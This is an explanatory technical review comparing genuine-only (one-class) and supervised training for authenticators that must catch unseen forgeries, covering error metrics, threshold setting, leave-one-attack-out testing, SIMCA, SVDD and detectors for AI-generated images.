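# Detecting unseen forgeries: training on genuine samples only versus training on known forgeries

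## What an authenticator decides and what makes a forgery unseen

An authenticator is a learned system that checks whether an input is what it is supposed to be. A banking app uses one to tell a live face from a photograph held up to the phone. A news desk may run one on a recording to check whether the voice came from a person or a speech synthesiser. A drug company's inspector uses one to tell an original label from a reprint by photographing its copy detection pattern, a dense printed block of black and white dots that loses detail when copied. A genuine sample, which papers also call "bona fide", is an input that is what it is supposed to be. Any other input is a forgery. An attack type is a particular way of making forgeries, such as using a silicone mask or a particular image generator.

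The builder has to train the system before knowing which forgeries it will have to detect. Genuine samples are usually easy to collect. Forgeries are harder to collect because somebody has to make or catch them, and forgers change their methods. The builder can train on genuine samples alone and reject anything too different from them, train on both genuine samples and known forgeries to separate the two, or combine these approaches. Researchers disagree about which works better against a kind of forgery nobody had collected before training. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they measure different errors and mean different things by "unseen".

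### From score to decision

Nearly every authenticator works in two steps. It computes a score for the input, then compares the score with a threshold. Take a high score to mean a suspicious input, as most work on anomaly detection does. (Speech researchers run the scale the other way: the rules of *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), a competition in detecting fake speech, ask for high scores on genuine recordings.)

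Suppose a tester runs 1,000 genuine samples and 100 forgeries through a detector that scores each one from 0 to 1, and tries four thresholds. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Genuine samples rejected | False rejection rate | Forgeries accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 31 of 100 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 18 of 100 | 18% |
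| 0.5 | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 2 of 100 | 2% |

A lower threshold stops more forgeries but turns away more honest users. At 0.5, both error rates are 8%, which is the equal error rate. The error counts still differ, because 8% of the 1,000 genuine inputs is 80 people wrongly turned away, while 8% of the 100 forgeries is 8 let in. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute here, since a detector that accepts everything gets 1,000 of the 1,100 inputs right, or 91%.

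The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one forgery and one genuine sample, in which the forgery has the higher score. Pairing every forgery with every genuine sample gives 100,000 pairs, so if the forgery scores higher in 97,600 of them, the AUC is 0.976. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The same number is the area under the curve that plots the share of forgeries caught against the share of genuine samples rejected as the threshold varies across its full range.

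Which threshold a builder should want depends on the cost of each mistake and on how common forgeries are. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, their account of the competition's fifth round, put this into a formula:

$$\text{cost} = \beta \times \text{false rejection rate} + \text{false acceptance rate}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{reject}}}{C_{\text{accept}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

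Here $C_{\text{reject}}$ is the cost of rejecting a genuine recording, $C_{\text{accept}}$ the cost of accepting a fake, and $\pi$ the share of fakes the operator expects. They assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine one, so β is 1.9. With these values, the cost is 0.23 at the 0.5 threshold in the table and 0.40 at the stricter 0.3 threshold, so the 0.5 threshold is better. If half of all recordings were fake, β would drop to 0.1 and the 0.3 threshold would have the lower cost.

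The names of the two errors differ from field to field, and some of them are traps.

| Field | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, standard terms | APCER | BPCER |
| Biometrics, older papers | FAR | FRR |
| Printed codes and speech | P_fa | P_miss |
| AI-generated images | false negative rate (one minus recall) | false positive rate |

*Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (Taran, Tutt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on printed codes, defines P_miss as the probability that the classifier rejects an original, whereas a reader used to fraud detection would expect a "miss" to be an undetected forgery. Speech researchers use the symbols the same way and expand P_fa as "false alarm", meaning an accepted fake. Image researchers would call that a false negative.

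ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing such systems, defines APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) separately for each "species" of forgery, meaning forgeries made by one recipe. Fake fingers cast from the same material by the same method are one species, even if their ridge patterns differ. The standard gives an example of why pooling results across species is risky. A tester tries ten species on two systems. One system stops every forgery of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall; the other stops 85% of each. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get past it every time.

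### Why a good AUC can go with a bad threshold

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example keeps the order the same, so the AUC is still 0.976. But if the threshold stays at 0.5, the authenticator now accepts all 100 forgeries. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, describes an existing detector with this fault, which ranks images well but scores nearly all of them, real and generated, below the threshold.

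New forgeries can produce the same effect without anyone touching the detector. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, explain it with Bayes' theorem. A detector trained on real and fake images learns, ideally, the log-odds that an image $x$ is fake:

$$f(x) = \log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{fake})}{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{real})} + \log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(\text{fake})}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{real})}$$

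The usual cutoff of 50% probability corresponds to $f(x) = 0$, and it is the right cutoff for the mixture of images in training. Now let a new generator appear while real photographs stay as they were. The correct log-odds then differ from $f(x)$ by

$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid \text{fake})}{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{fake})} + \text{a term for any change in how common fakes are}$$

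and unless $\Delta(x)$ is zero, the old cutoff is in the wrong place. In practice the new fakes may lack some blemish that the old ones had, so their scores slide as a group towards those of real photographs while mostly staying above them. The ranking survives and the threshold doesn't.

Yang and colleagues then assume that $\Delta(x)$ is roughly the same for all the new fakes, so moving the cutoff by one fixed amount corrects the problem. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption. Two probability densities must each integrate to one, so they can differ by a constant factor wherever new fakes occur only if the new fakes fill some part of the region that the old ones filled. The assumption may still be useful as a rule of thumb. The correction also needs a sample of inputs from the new situation, though the inputs need not be labelled.

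A different failure arises when one threshold is used for several kinds of genuine sample. Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for codes from more than one printer in *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection*. For example, originals from printer A might score between 1 and 2 and their forgeries between 3 and 4, while originals from printer B score between 5 and 6 and their forgeries between 7 and 8. The AUC for each printer is 1, but a threshold of 2.5 rejects every original from B, and a threshold of 6.5 accepts every forgery from A. Pooling the two printers in equal numbers lowers the AUC to 0.75, revealing a problem that averaging the separate AUCs would hide.

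Even with a well-placed threshold, a detector can perform worse than its AUC suggests, because the AUC includes operating points that nobody would choose. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, where a platform can tolerate very few false alarms. In the example above, the AUC is 0.976, but an operator who may reject no more than 1% of genuine samples accepts 31% of the forgeries.

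The source of a reported threshold therefore matters. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) picks the cutoff that best separates the classes on the evaluation images, so it does not rely on accuracy as a main measure. Wang and colleagues call a threshold chosen using the test labels an "oracle" and also compute the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. An equal error rate found on the test data is an oracle figure too, since finding the threshold where the two error rates are equal requires labelled forgeries of the kind under test. Arashloo and Kittler (2018), in *On the Use of Client-Specific Information for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, avoid this by finding that threshold on a separate development set and applying it to the test set. They then report the average of the two error rates on the test set, known as the half total error rate.

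### What each way of training needs

One-class training uses genuine samples only. The system learns what they have in common and scores an input by how far it departs from that. The builder needs genuine samples that cover the full range of printers, phones, voices and skin tones the system will serve. The builder can also use genuine samples to set the threshold. A builder willing to reject 3% of them scores 1,000 that the system has not trained on and puts the threshold just below the 30th highest score. Atoki and colleagues instead set the threshold at the mean score of held-out originals plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the multiple were one and the scores followed a bell curve, this would reject about 16% of originals. Both methods let the builder control the false rejection rate, but measuring the false acceptance rate requires forgeries.

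Supervised training uses labelled genuine samples and known forgeries, and the system learns whatever separates them. The builder needs forgeries in some quantity and variety. The threshold may be the default 50% or the best cutoff on a development set containing both classes. The builder can also estimate both error rates, and the estimates are valid for forgeries like the ones collected. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that this becomes an ordinary two-class problem if the collected anomalies are representative of future ones, and that they rarely are, because an anomaly is by definition anything that isn't normal.

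Hybrid training models the genuine class tightly and also uses some forgeries. These may be a few real ones, artificial ones made by damaging genuine samples, or borrowed ones. Ruff and colleagues describe a borrowing method called Outlier Exposure, in which the builder takes a large stock of loosely related material, such as photographs from the internet, and labels it all abnormal. The builder can then set the threshold using genuine samples alone or both classes.

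Papers that use the phrase "one-class" differ in whether they use forgeries to set the threshold. Arashloo and Kittler train on genuine faces only, but they set the threshold where the two error rates are equal on the development set, which requires forgeries. Atoki and colleagues use no counterfeits for either training or the threshold, which is the only option for a builder who has no forgeries. If a few undetected forgeries have slipped into the "genuine" training data, a one-class system learns to treat them as normal.

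### What "unseen" can mean

In the strict sense, an unseen forgery belongs to an attack type that was absent from the training data, and nothing else has changed, including how genuine samples look. For example, the phone model and lighting are the same as in training, but the person in front of the phone wears a resin mask, and the only forgeries in the training data were printed photographs. Yang and colleagues' formula covers this case.

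A known type of attack can also appear in new conditions, as when someone holds up a printed photograph, as in training, but to a different camera or under different lighting. This is usually called domain shift, and it causes a different problem because genuine samples change too. A one-class system may score a genuine label from a new factory as just as abnormal as a counterfeit, so the first sign can be a rise in false rejections even when there are no forgeries. Ruff and colleagues name lighting and recording devices from different manufacturers as typical causes. Tests of face systems often fail to separate new conditions from new attack types. Arashloo and Kittler observe that most researchers who train on one database and test on another are really examining new imaging conditions, and that few examine new attack types. Some studies test the two separately, such as *Asymmetric Modality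 Translation For Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021), which uses one protocol that withholds an attack type from training and another that withholds a lighting condition.

A forgery made with a familiar generator and received through a familiar microphone can still be new if its maker kept adjusting it until detectors failed to flag it. For *ASVspoof 5*, Wang and colleagues had volunteers clone voices, test the clones against surrogate detectors (stand-ins for the systems that competitors would later build), and adjust their synthesisers based on the results. Some of the fakes also went through a filter designed to mislead detectors. A fixed collection of forgeries can only capture tuning against the detectors that existed when it was assembled. The ISO/IEC standard treats the attacker's effort as part of the measurement, since a more skilled tester with the same materials may get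 a higher error rate.

A new attack type and a domain shift can occur together, as when a messaging app compresses a new image generator's output before it reaches the detector. If the detector then performs badly, that result alone isn't enough to determine which of the two was the cause.

### Leaving one attack type out

Researchers can't test a detector on forgeries that don't exist yet, so they treat some existing ones as unseen. In a leave-one-attack-out test, they remove one attack type from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and measure how well it catches the type they removed. They then repeat this for each of the other types.

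In *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), the experimenters remove all iris images of one attack type. They split the rest 80 to 20 into training and validation sets, with each remaining type equally represented in both, and use these to build the detector. The test set contains the removed type and real irises from a separately collected benchmark, so that the genuine images are new as well. The removed type should also stay out of the validation or development set, as it does in *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), because it could otherwise influence the threshold and would no longer be unseen.

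The procedure is laborious for supervised detectors. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2018) uses twelve spoof materials and so has to train twelve networks. A purely one-class detector needs training only once, because its training data contains no forgeries to remove.

The weak point is how "one type" is defined, because a removed type may closely resemble one that stayed in. *MixNet for Generalized Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) trains on silicone masks and counts paper masks, transparent masks and mannequin heads as unseen, but expects the system to handle them because they are "similar but unseen". Arashloo and Kittler decline to call an earlier test fully unseen for this reason. It left out either printed photographs, digital photographs or video, but in some rounds similar video replays appeared in both training and testing. The overlap can be even closer in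 speech. Several of the numbered attacks in *ASVspoof 5* are variants of one another, and one synthesiser in the development set returns in the evaluation set with a different final stage, which turns its output into sound.

A stricter design withholds a whole family of related forgeries from training. *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods* (2020) does this, in one round withholding every overlay (a thin layer worn over a real fingertip) so that the detector trains only on full fake fingers. This comes closer to testing the detector on an unexpected forgery, but people still have to define the families, and their groupings may not match the differences a detector measures. For example, two masks that look alike to a person can reflect infrared light quite differently.

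The number of possible forgery types is also a problem. According to the ISO/IEC standard, varying the material, age, moisture and mixture of fake fingerprints would easily yield tens of thousands of types, and error rates measured on one set of forgeries cannot be assumed to hold for another. A leave-one-attack-out average over seven or twelve types covers only forgeries that somebody thought to make. The test also leaves the camera, the lighting and the forger's knowledge of the detector unchanged, so a good result is evidence about new attack types in familiar conditions, but little evidence about domain shift or forgeries tuned to the detector.

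## The case for training on genuine samples only

Supporters of one-class training argue that because future forgeries are missing from both the training data and the tests, developers should model genuine samples, which a laboratory can collect properly. Analytical chemists, who check whether medicines and foods match their labels, have worked out this argument in detail. Some biometrics researchers make much the same case for faces.

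### Why forgeries make a poor class

To a chemist, a class is a group of samples with similar characteristics. Genuine tablets of one brand form a class because they are all made with the same recipe and the same kind of machinery. Counterfeits of the brand have no common origin, so one may contain chalk and no drug, while another contains the right drug at half the dose. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues (2025), in *One class classification (class modelling)*, therefore call the usual choice between authentic and everything else an "ill-posed question". The samples in the second group don't occupy a distinct region of the measurements, and nobody can collect a representative set of them. Splitting the known counterfeits into several classes doesn't help, because a standard discriminant method, which learns boundaries between classes, assigns every new sample to one of its existing classes, even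 a new kind of counterfeit.

A rule trained on known forgeries can rate a new kind of forgery as almost certainly genuine, as an invented example shows. Suppose a measurement averages 0 on genuine tablets and 4 on known counterfeits, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both follow bell curves and are equally common, the ideal two-class rule computes log-odds of forgery of $4x-8$ and puts the boundary at 2. A typical genuine tablet, at $x=0$, gets odds of about 3,000 to 1 that it is genuine. Then a counterfeiter changes the recipe, and the new tablets measure −6. They are six standard deviations from the genuine average, yet the formula gives odds of about 80 trillion to 1 that they are genuine. A one-class rule that accepts only values between −2 and 2 rejects them, but it also rejects about 5% of genuine tablets.

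Rodionova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2016), in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication*, argue that the main fault of discriminant methods is that they cannot properly classify a sample that belongs to none of the predefined classes. They compare two standard tools on a real-world example. PLS-DA (partial least squares discriminant analysis) looks for combinations of measurements that best predict the class label. DD-SIMCA models one class by itself and tests whether a new sample fits it. They conclude that discriminant techniques perform poorly at authentication.

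The two-class boundary also depends on which forgeries the laboratory has. Oliveri's *Class-modelling in food analytical chemistry* gives an example with two measurements, where small changes to the non-genuine samples move that boundary considerably. The outline around the genuine class does not move, because it was drawn without those samples. Chemists have been slow to act on this. Of one hundred food-authentication papers that Oliveri examined, more than half used discriminant methods. A partial remedy is to modify the discriminant method so that it rejects samples too far from the known classes. Strani and colleagues grant that this makes such methods more versatile but think some drawbacks remain.

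Image detectors can fail in a similar way. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, trained several existing detectors on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on images from fifteen. One detector, NPR, labeled nearly all the real photographs as real, but it also labeled most images from unfamiliar generators as real, and on some test sets it caught almost no fakes. It had apparently learned the marks of one generator and labeled images without them as real.

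In *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion*, Arashloo (2019) argues that a two-class learner has to treat printed photographs, replayed videos, masks and make-up as one group, although they have little in common. Genuine faces vary less. Early databases held a single attack type, usually printed paper. Newer ones hold more, but an attacker can always invent another. Arashloo also sees a practical advantage in that a bank can build a separate model for each customer from enrolment pictures, whereas two-class training would require forgeries of that customer. Another is that the bank can update the model with genuine pictures that accumulate during use. This second advantage is less certain, because the authenticator decides which pictures are genuine, and a mask it wrongly accepts could enter the next model as a genuine face.

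Genuine selfies and photographs are plentiful, but authenticated farm produce is less so. *Novel Analytical Workflow for Tracing Synthetic Caffeine Adulteration in Amazonian Guaraná* describes a DD-SIMCA model for guaraná, a caffeine-rich seed, built from 40 authentic samples, with 27 used to fit the model and 13 to check it. Even if a model accepts all 13, it could still wrongly reject as many as 21% of genuine samples in general (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The researchers tested rejection on another 120 samples, which they had adulterated themselves. They also caution that rejection shows only that a sample is inconsistent with the authentic profile, because a one-class model cannot identify the kind of fraud.

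Counterfeits that contain the right ingredients are the hardest test of the argument. Balyklova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2018) studied medicines with the same chemical composition as the genuine product, made by underground manufacturers who ignore production rules. They applied DD-SIMCA to each medicine's near-infrared spectrum, which reflects the fillers and manufacturing conditions as well as the drug. The approach assumes that genuine samples share a production process, and that a forger who copies the recipe will still get something else in the process wrong.

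### Drawing a boundary in fixed measurements

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) defines the task as finding the rule with the lowest false acceptance rate among those whose false rejection rate does not exceed a chosen limit. Without forgeries, the builder can't measure false acceptances, so most methods reject samples in regions where genuine ones are rare, assuming that forgeries will fall there.

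SIMCA (soft independent modelling of class analogy), which the chemist Svante Wold published in 1976, is the method chemists use most. It begins by subtracting the genuine average from every measurement. It then finds the few directions, called principal components, along which genuine samples vary most. For a new sample $x$ it computes two distances:

$$\text{SD} = x^\top P\Lambda^{-1}P^\top x, \qquad \text{OD} = \lVert x^\top(I-PP^\top)\rVert^2$$

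The columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance of the genuine samples along each. The score distance (SD) is large when a sample lies unusually far out along these directions. The orthogonal distance (OD) is the squared length of the part of the sample that lies outside them.

If two measurements rise and fall together in genuine tablets, with a variance of 4 along their shared direction, a tablet at (1, 1) has a score distance (SD) of 0.5 and an orthogonal distance (OD) of 0, so it looks ordinary. A tablet at (6, 6) has the right proportions but an SD of 18. A tablet at (1, −1) has an SD of 0 but an OD of 2, because the combination is wrong even though each reading is unremarkable. The model's builder chooses what share of genuine samples to reject, say 5%, and sets limits on both distances using their distributions among genuine samples. DD-SIMCA, the "data-driven"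 version, estimates the shape of those distributions from the data.

Density models estimate how common each kind of genuine sample is. In the definition Ruff and colleagues use, an anomaly is any point where the density of normal data is at or below a threshold. They call the underlying premise the concentration assumption: most normal data must fit inside a small, bounded region, while the anomalies may be scattered anywhere. A Gaussian mixture is a flexible way to estimate the density:

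$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each of the $K$ bell-shaped components has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$. The suspicion score is $-\log p(x)$, and the threshold is a high percentile of that score among held-out genuine samples. The number of components matters. If originals from one printer measure about 0 and those from another about 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, a single bell curve fitted to both peaks at 5, where there are no originals. With two components, the density at 5 is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at either peak.

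Support vector data description, or SVDD, skips the density and looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the genuine samples. It chooses a centre $a$ and a radius $R$ to minimise

$$R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_i-a\rVert^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The slack term $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the squared distance of sample $i$ exceeds the squared radius, and $C$ is the weight on each unit of excess in the objective. Without slack, a single mislabelled or badly photographed original could inflate the sphere. Suppose there are 100 samples and $C$ is 0.2. Reducing $R^2$ by one unit lowers the objective by 1 but adds 0.2 for every sample left outside, so the sphere shrinks until five samples are outside. $C$ therefore determines roughly how many genuine samples the sphere excludes.

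The one-class support vector machine reaches a similar result with a flat boundary. It first maps each sample to a new set of features, $\phi(x)$, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two samples are. It then looks for the flat surface that separates the samples from the origin by the widest margin:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0$$

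A new input fails if $w\cdot\phi(x)$ is less than $\rho$. With the common Gaussian kernel, $w\cdot\phi(x)$ is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to some of the training samples, so it approaches zero for an input that resembles none of them. The origin therefore stands in for a forgery, without anyone having to collect one. Arashloo uses the same idea in a regression, where every genuine training face must score 1 and an imaginary forgery at the origin scores 0.

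The parameter $\nu$ sets an upper limit on the fraction of training samples that fall outside the boundary and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors, the samples on or beyond the boundary that alone determine where it lies. With 1,000 originals and $\nu=0.03$, at most 30 fall outside and at least 30 are support vectors. For the Gaussian kernel, this method and SVDD give identical solutions because every sample lies at the same distance from the origin, on the surface of a sphere. The plane fitted by this method and the smaller sphere fitted by SVDD cut off the same cap of that surface.

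Since $\nu$ and $C$ control errors on the training samples, new originals may fail more often. Scoring held-out originals and adjusting $\rho$ or $R$ until the desired share passes corrects this, but it doesn't check the shape of the boundary. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that neither method guarantees the smallest possible region, so a detector can reject exactly 3% of originals and still have a larger acceptance region than necessary, which gives forgeries more room to pass.

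### Letting a network learn the measurements

All of these methods depend on measurements or a kernel that somebody fixed in advance. That works for a spectrum, where distance between samples already means something, and much less well for the raw pixels of a photograph. Deep SVDD, which dates from 2018, has a neural network learn the features as well. The network, with weights $W$, turns each input into an embedding $\phi(x;W)$, and training pulls the embeddings of genuine samples towards a centre $c$:

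$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F^2$$

The last term penalises large weights in each layer $\ell$. An input's suspicion score is its squared distance from $c$, and the threshold is again a percentile of the scores of held-out genuine samples.

However, the network can reach a perfect training result by outputting $c$ for every input. The average distance is then zero, but every forgery also scores zero. The usual precautions prevent the easy ways this collapse can happen. The builder fixes $c$ at the average embedding from the untrained network, omits bias terms (constants a layer adds regardless of its input), and avoids activation functions that level off, since a saturated unit can act as a constant.

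A total collapse would be easy to see on held-out genuine samples, because they would all get the same score. A partial collapse is harder to notice. A network trained on printed codes might keep the overall pattern but discard the ragged edges of the dots, where a good copy differs from an original, and the scores of genuine samples would still look normal.

Reconstruction gives the network something to do that a constant output cannot satisfy. An autoencoder has an encoder $E$ that squeezes the input into a short description and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the input from it. Training on genuine samples minimises the error

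$$r(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

The short description has room only for the regularities of genuine samples, so the network should rebuild an unusual input inaccurately. SIMCA's orthogonal distance (OD) is a linear form of the same idea, since it is the error left after rebuilding a sample from a few principal components. Strani and colleagues describe autoencoder-type networks, which chemists still rarely use, as a nonlinear version of this. The first such models judged a sample by its reconstruction error alone. Later ones also checked how far the sample's short description lay from the centre of the genuine samples' descriptions, much as SIMCA uses both OD and score distance (SD).

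A diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, can do the same job in a different way. The builder trains it on genuine samples only. To test an input $x$, the system adds random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

cleans the result with the network and measures how far the restored version is from the original. Details that are foreign to genuine samples tend to come back replaced by genuine-looking ones. The amount of noise, which $\bar\alpha_t$ controls, is a delicate choice. With too little, the forged details survive and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. With too much, even a genuine sample comes back as a different one. Because the noise is random, the score changes from run to run, so it is safer to average several runs and treat the held-out genuine samples in exactly the same way when setting the threshold.

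For both kinds of reconstruction, the threshold is a high percentile of the error on held-out genuine samples. A powerful autoencoder may learn to copy images in general, and then it rebuilds forgeries as accurately as originals. Testing on genuine data alone will not reveal this failure.

### Recent detectors for generated images

He and colleagues apply reconstruction to embeddings instead of pixels, in a method they call single-class attribution modelling. A frozen copy of CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, turns each image into a feature vector $f(x)$. An encoder and decoder then learn to rebuild the vectors of one class only. What remains is the attribution deviation,

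$$A(x)=\lvert f(x)-D(E(f(x)))\rvert$$

which the method computes separately for every feature, so it is a whole vector of errors. The single class can be real photographs or the output of one image generator.

This detector still needs forgeries for training, because only its encoder and decoder learn from a single class. A small classifier then uses the vector of errors to classify the image as real or generated, and He and colleagues train it on labelled images of both kinds.

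When it modelled real photographs and took its training images from ProGAN, an older generator, the method averaged 91.7% accuracy over fifteen generators. VIB-Net, a supervised detector that also starts from CLIP, averaged 83.0%. The gap was much smaller on average precision (94.2% against 93.0%), which, like AUC, depends only on how the detector ranks images. Much of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from where the scores fall relative to the fixed 50% cutoff, and relatively little from better separation of real and generated images. The method's accuracy on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, was only 70%.

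When the encoder and decoder modelled ProGAN's images instead of real photographs, accuracy was practically the same, at 91.4%. If modelling works because genuine samples are uniquely coherent, accuracy should have dropped. It seems that any class with a common origin will do, including the output of a single generator. This supports modelling some class tightly, but weakens the claim that the class has to be the genuine one.

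Choi, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, go further and do no training of their own. Their method, WaRPAD, uses DINOv2, a network pretrained to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. Cropping and resizing considerably change the fine differences between neighbouring pixels. Choi and colleagues therefore reason that small changes to fine detail should alter the embedding of a real photograph less than that of a generated image.

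WaRPAD enlarges or shrinks the image to a standard size and cuts it into 16 or 36 square patches. For each patch $x$ it extracts the fine detail $\text{HF}(x)$ with a Haar wavelet, a simple filter built from differences between neighbouring pixels, and weakens that detail by a tenth. It then compares the embeddings before and after:

$$\text{HFwav}(x)=\cos\big(f(x),\ f(x-0.1\,\text{HF}(x))\big)$$

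The final score is the average over the patches, and a high score indicates a real image. Choi and colleagues report only AUC and set no threshold. A developer could set one using only real photographs, as long as they resemble the photographs the detector will check.

They tested it on three collections of real and generated images, next to two supervised detectors and AEROBLADE, another training-free method.

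| Detector | Detector's training images | Synthbuster | GenImage | LSUN-Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaRPAD | none | 0.834 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| AEROBLADE | none | 0.703 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| AIDE | ImageNet photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 0.648 | 0.969 | 0.825 |
| FatFormer | LSUN photographs, ProGAN images | 0.516 | 0.847 | 0.921 |

*Mean AUC on each collection, from Choi and colleagues.*

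AIDE beats WaRPAD on GenImage, which takes its real photographs from ImageNet and includes images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each supervised detector does best on the collection whose real photographs come from the same source as those it was trained on. Supporters of one-class training would predict the drop on other collections, but the real photographs change along with the generators, so the drop could come from new forgeries, domain shift, or both.

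AEROBLADE shows how much reconstruction depends on what the network learned to rebuild. It passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and treats a *small* error as a sign of forgery, because the autoencoder reproduces images from that family of generators unusually well. In the Synthbuster collection, its AUC was 0.950 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.392 on DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator. WaRPAD did poorly on the later DALL-E 3, with an AUC of 0.422, so it tended to rate those images as more real than the photographs.

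### Where forgeries still enter the design

A critic can object that hardly any of these detectors is strictly "genuine only". Designers may draw on what they know about forgeries even when the training data contains none. Arashloo notes that work on face attacks relies on texture partly because researchers assume that forgeries introduce patterns that live faces lack. WaRPAD disturbs fine detail because earlier studies found that generated images differ from photographs there.

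A detector trained only on genuine samples can still have settings chosen using forgeries. Choi and colleagues compared twelve wavelets at three levels of detail by their AUC on Synthbuster, which can't be calculated without the fakes. Their chosen setting scored 0.834, while 30 of the 36 combinations scored below 0.6. They also used a larger image size for Synthbuster than for the other two collections. In chemistry, Strani and colleagues call tuning "rigorous" when it uses only the modelled class and "compliant" when it also uses samples from outside that class, for instance to choose the number of principal components. They found the two about equally common in recent studies.

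| Method | What learns from genuine samples only | Where forgeries enter |
|---|---|---|
| SIMCA, rigorous tuning | the whole model | testing only |
| SIMCA, compliant tuning | the principal components | the number of components, sometimes the limits |
| WaRPAD | nothing, since there is no training | the comparison of wavelets |
| Attribution modelling on real photographs | the encoder and decoder | the final classifier |

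A supporter can fairly reply that picking one of 36 settings conveys only about five bits of information about the fakes. That is far too little to memorise the marks of a particular generator, whereas supervised training adjusts thousands or millions of weights to fit the fakes. Choi and colleagues found that many of the failing wavelets also disturbed the embeddings of real photographs, so a builder could have ruled out those wavelets without using any fakes.

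Five bits of information are still enough to determine which kind of difference the detector looks for, and a new generator's images may not show that difference. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may become less effective once generators reproduce fine detail so accurately that the pretrained network cannot distinguish their images from real ones. A stricter test of genuine-only training would use only real photographs to choose the features, settings and threshold, then evaluate the detector on forgeries that played no part in its design.

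## The case for training on many known forgeries

Supporters of supervised training see forgeries as the output of a limited number of processes that leave similar traces, whereas the chemists see counterfeits with no common origin. Two image generators from rival companies, for example, may both build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A classifier trained on labelled forgeries can learn to detect such traces even when they are faint.

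An invented example shows why training on known forgeries helps when traces are faint. Suppose an authenticator takes 1,000 independent measurements, each averaging 0 on genuine samples with a standard deviation of 1. Forgeries differ in only one measurement, where they average 4. A one-class detector that adds up the squared measurements gets a total of about 1,000 for genuine samples, with a standard deviation of about 45. Forgeries raise the average total by only 16, so the detector's AUC is about 0.60. A classifier that has learned which measurement differs reaches 0.998. But if a new kind of forgery leaves its trace in a different measurement, the one-class detector still gets 0.60 and the classifier drops to 0.5. The case for supervised training therefore depends on new forgeries sharing traces with old ones.

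Genuine photographs are also harder to model than genuine tablets, which share a recipe. In *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) say that measuring departures from the distribution of real images would be ideal, but that real images are too diverse for anyone to model that distribution.

### How a classifier learns shortcuts

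A typical detector has a network that turns the input into an embedding and a final layer that turns the embedding into a probability $p(x)$ that the input is fake. Training adjusts both to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x\ \text{fake}} \log p(x) \;-\; \sum_{x\ \text{genuine}} \log\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

If the network gives a forgery a 60% probability of being forged, that forgery adds 0.51 to this loss, and its gradient for the final layer's weights is proportional to the remaining error, 0.4. Once some feature raises the probability to 99%, both figures fall to about 0.01. So the first useful feature the network learns leaves little error for a second one to correct. Features that known forgeries share with genuine samples don't reduce the loss, so training does nothing to preserve them, even if a future forgery would lack them.

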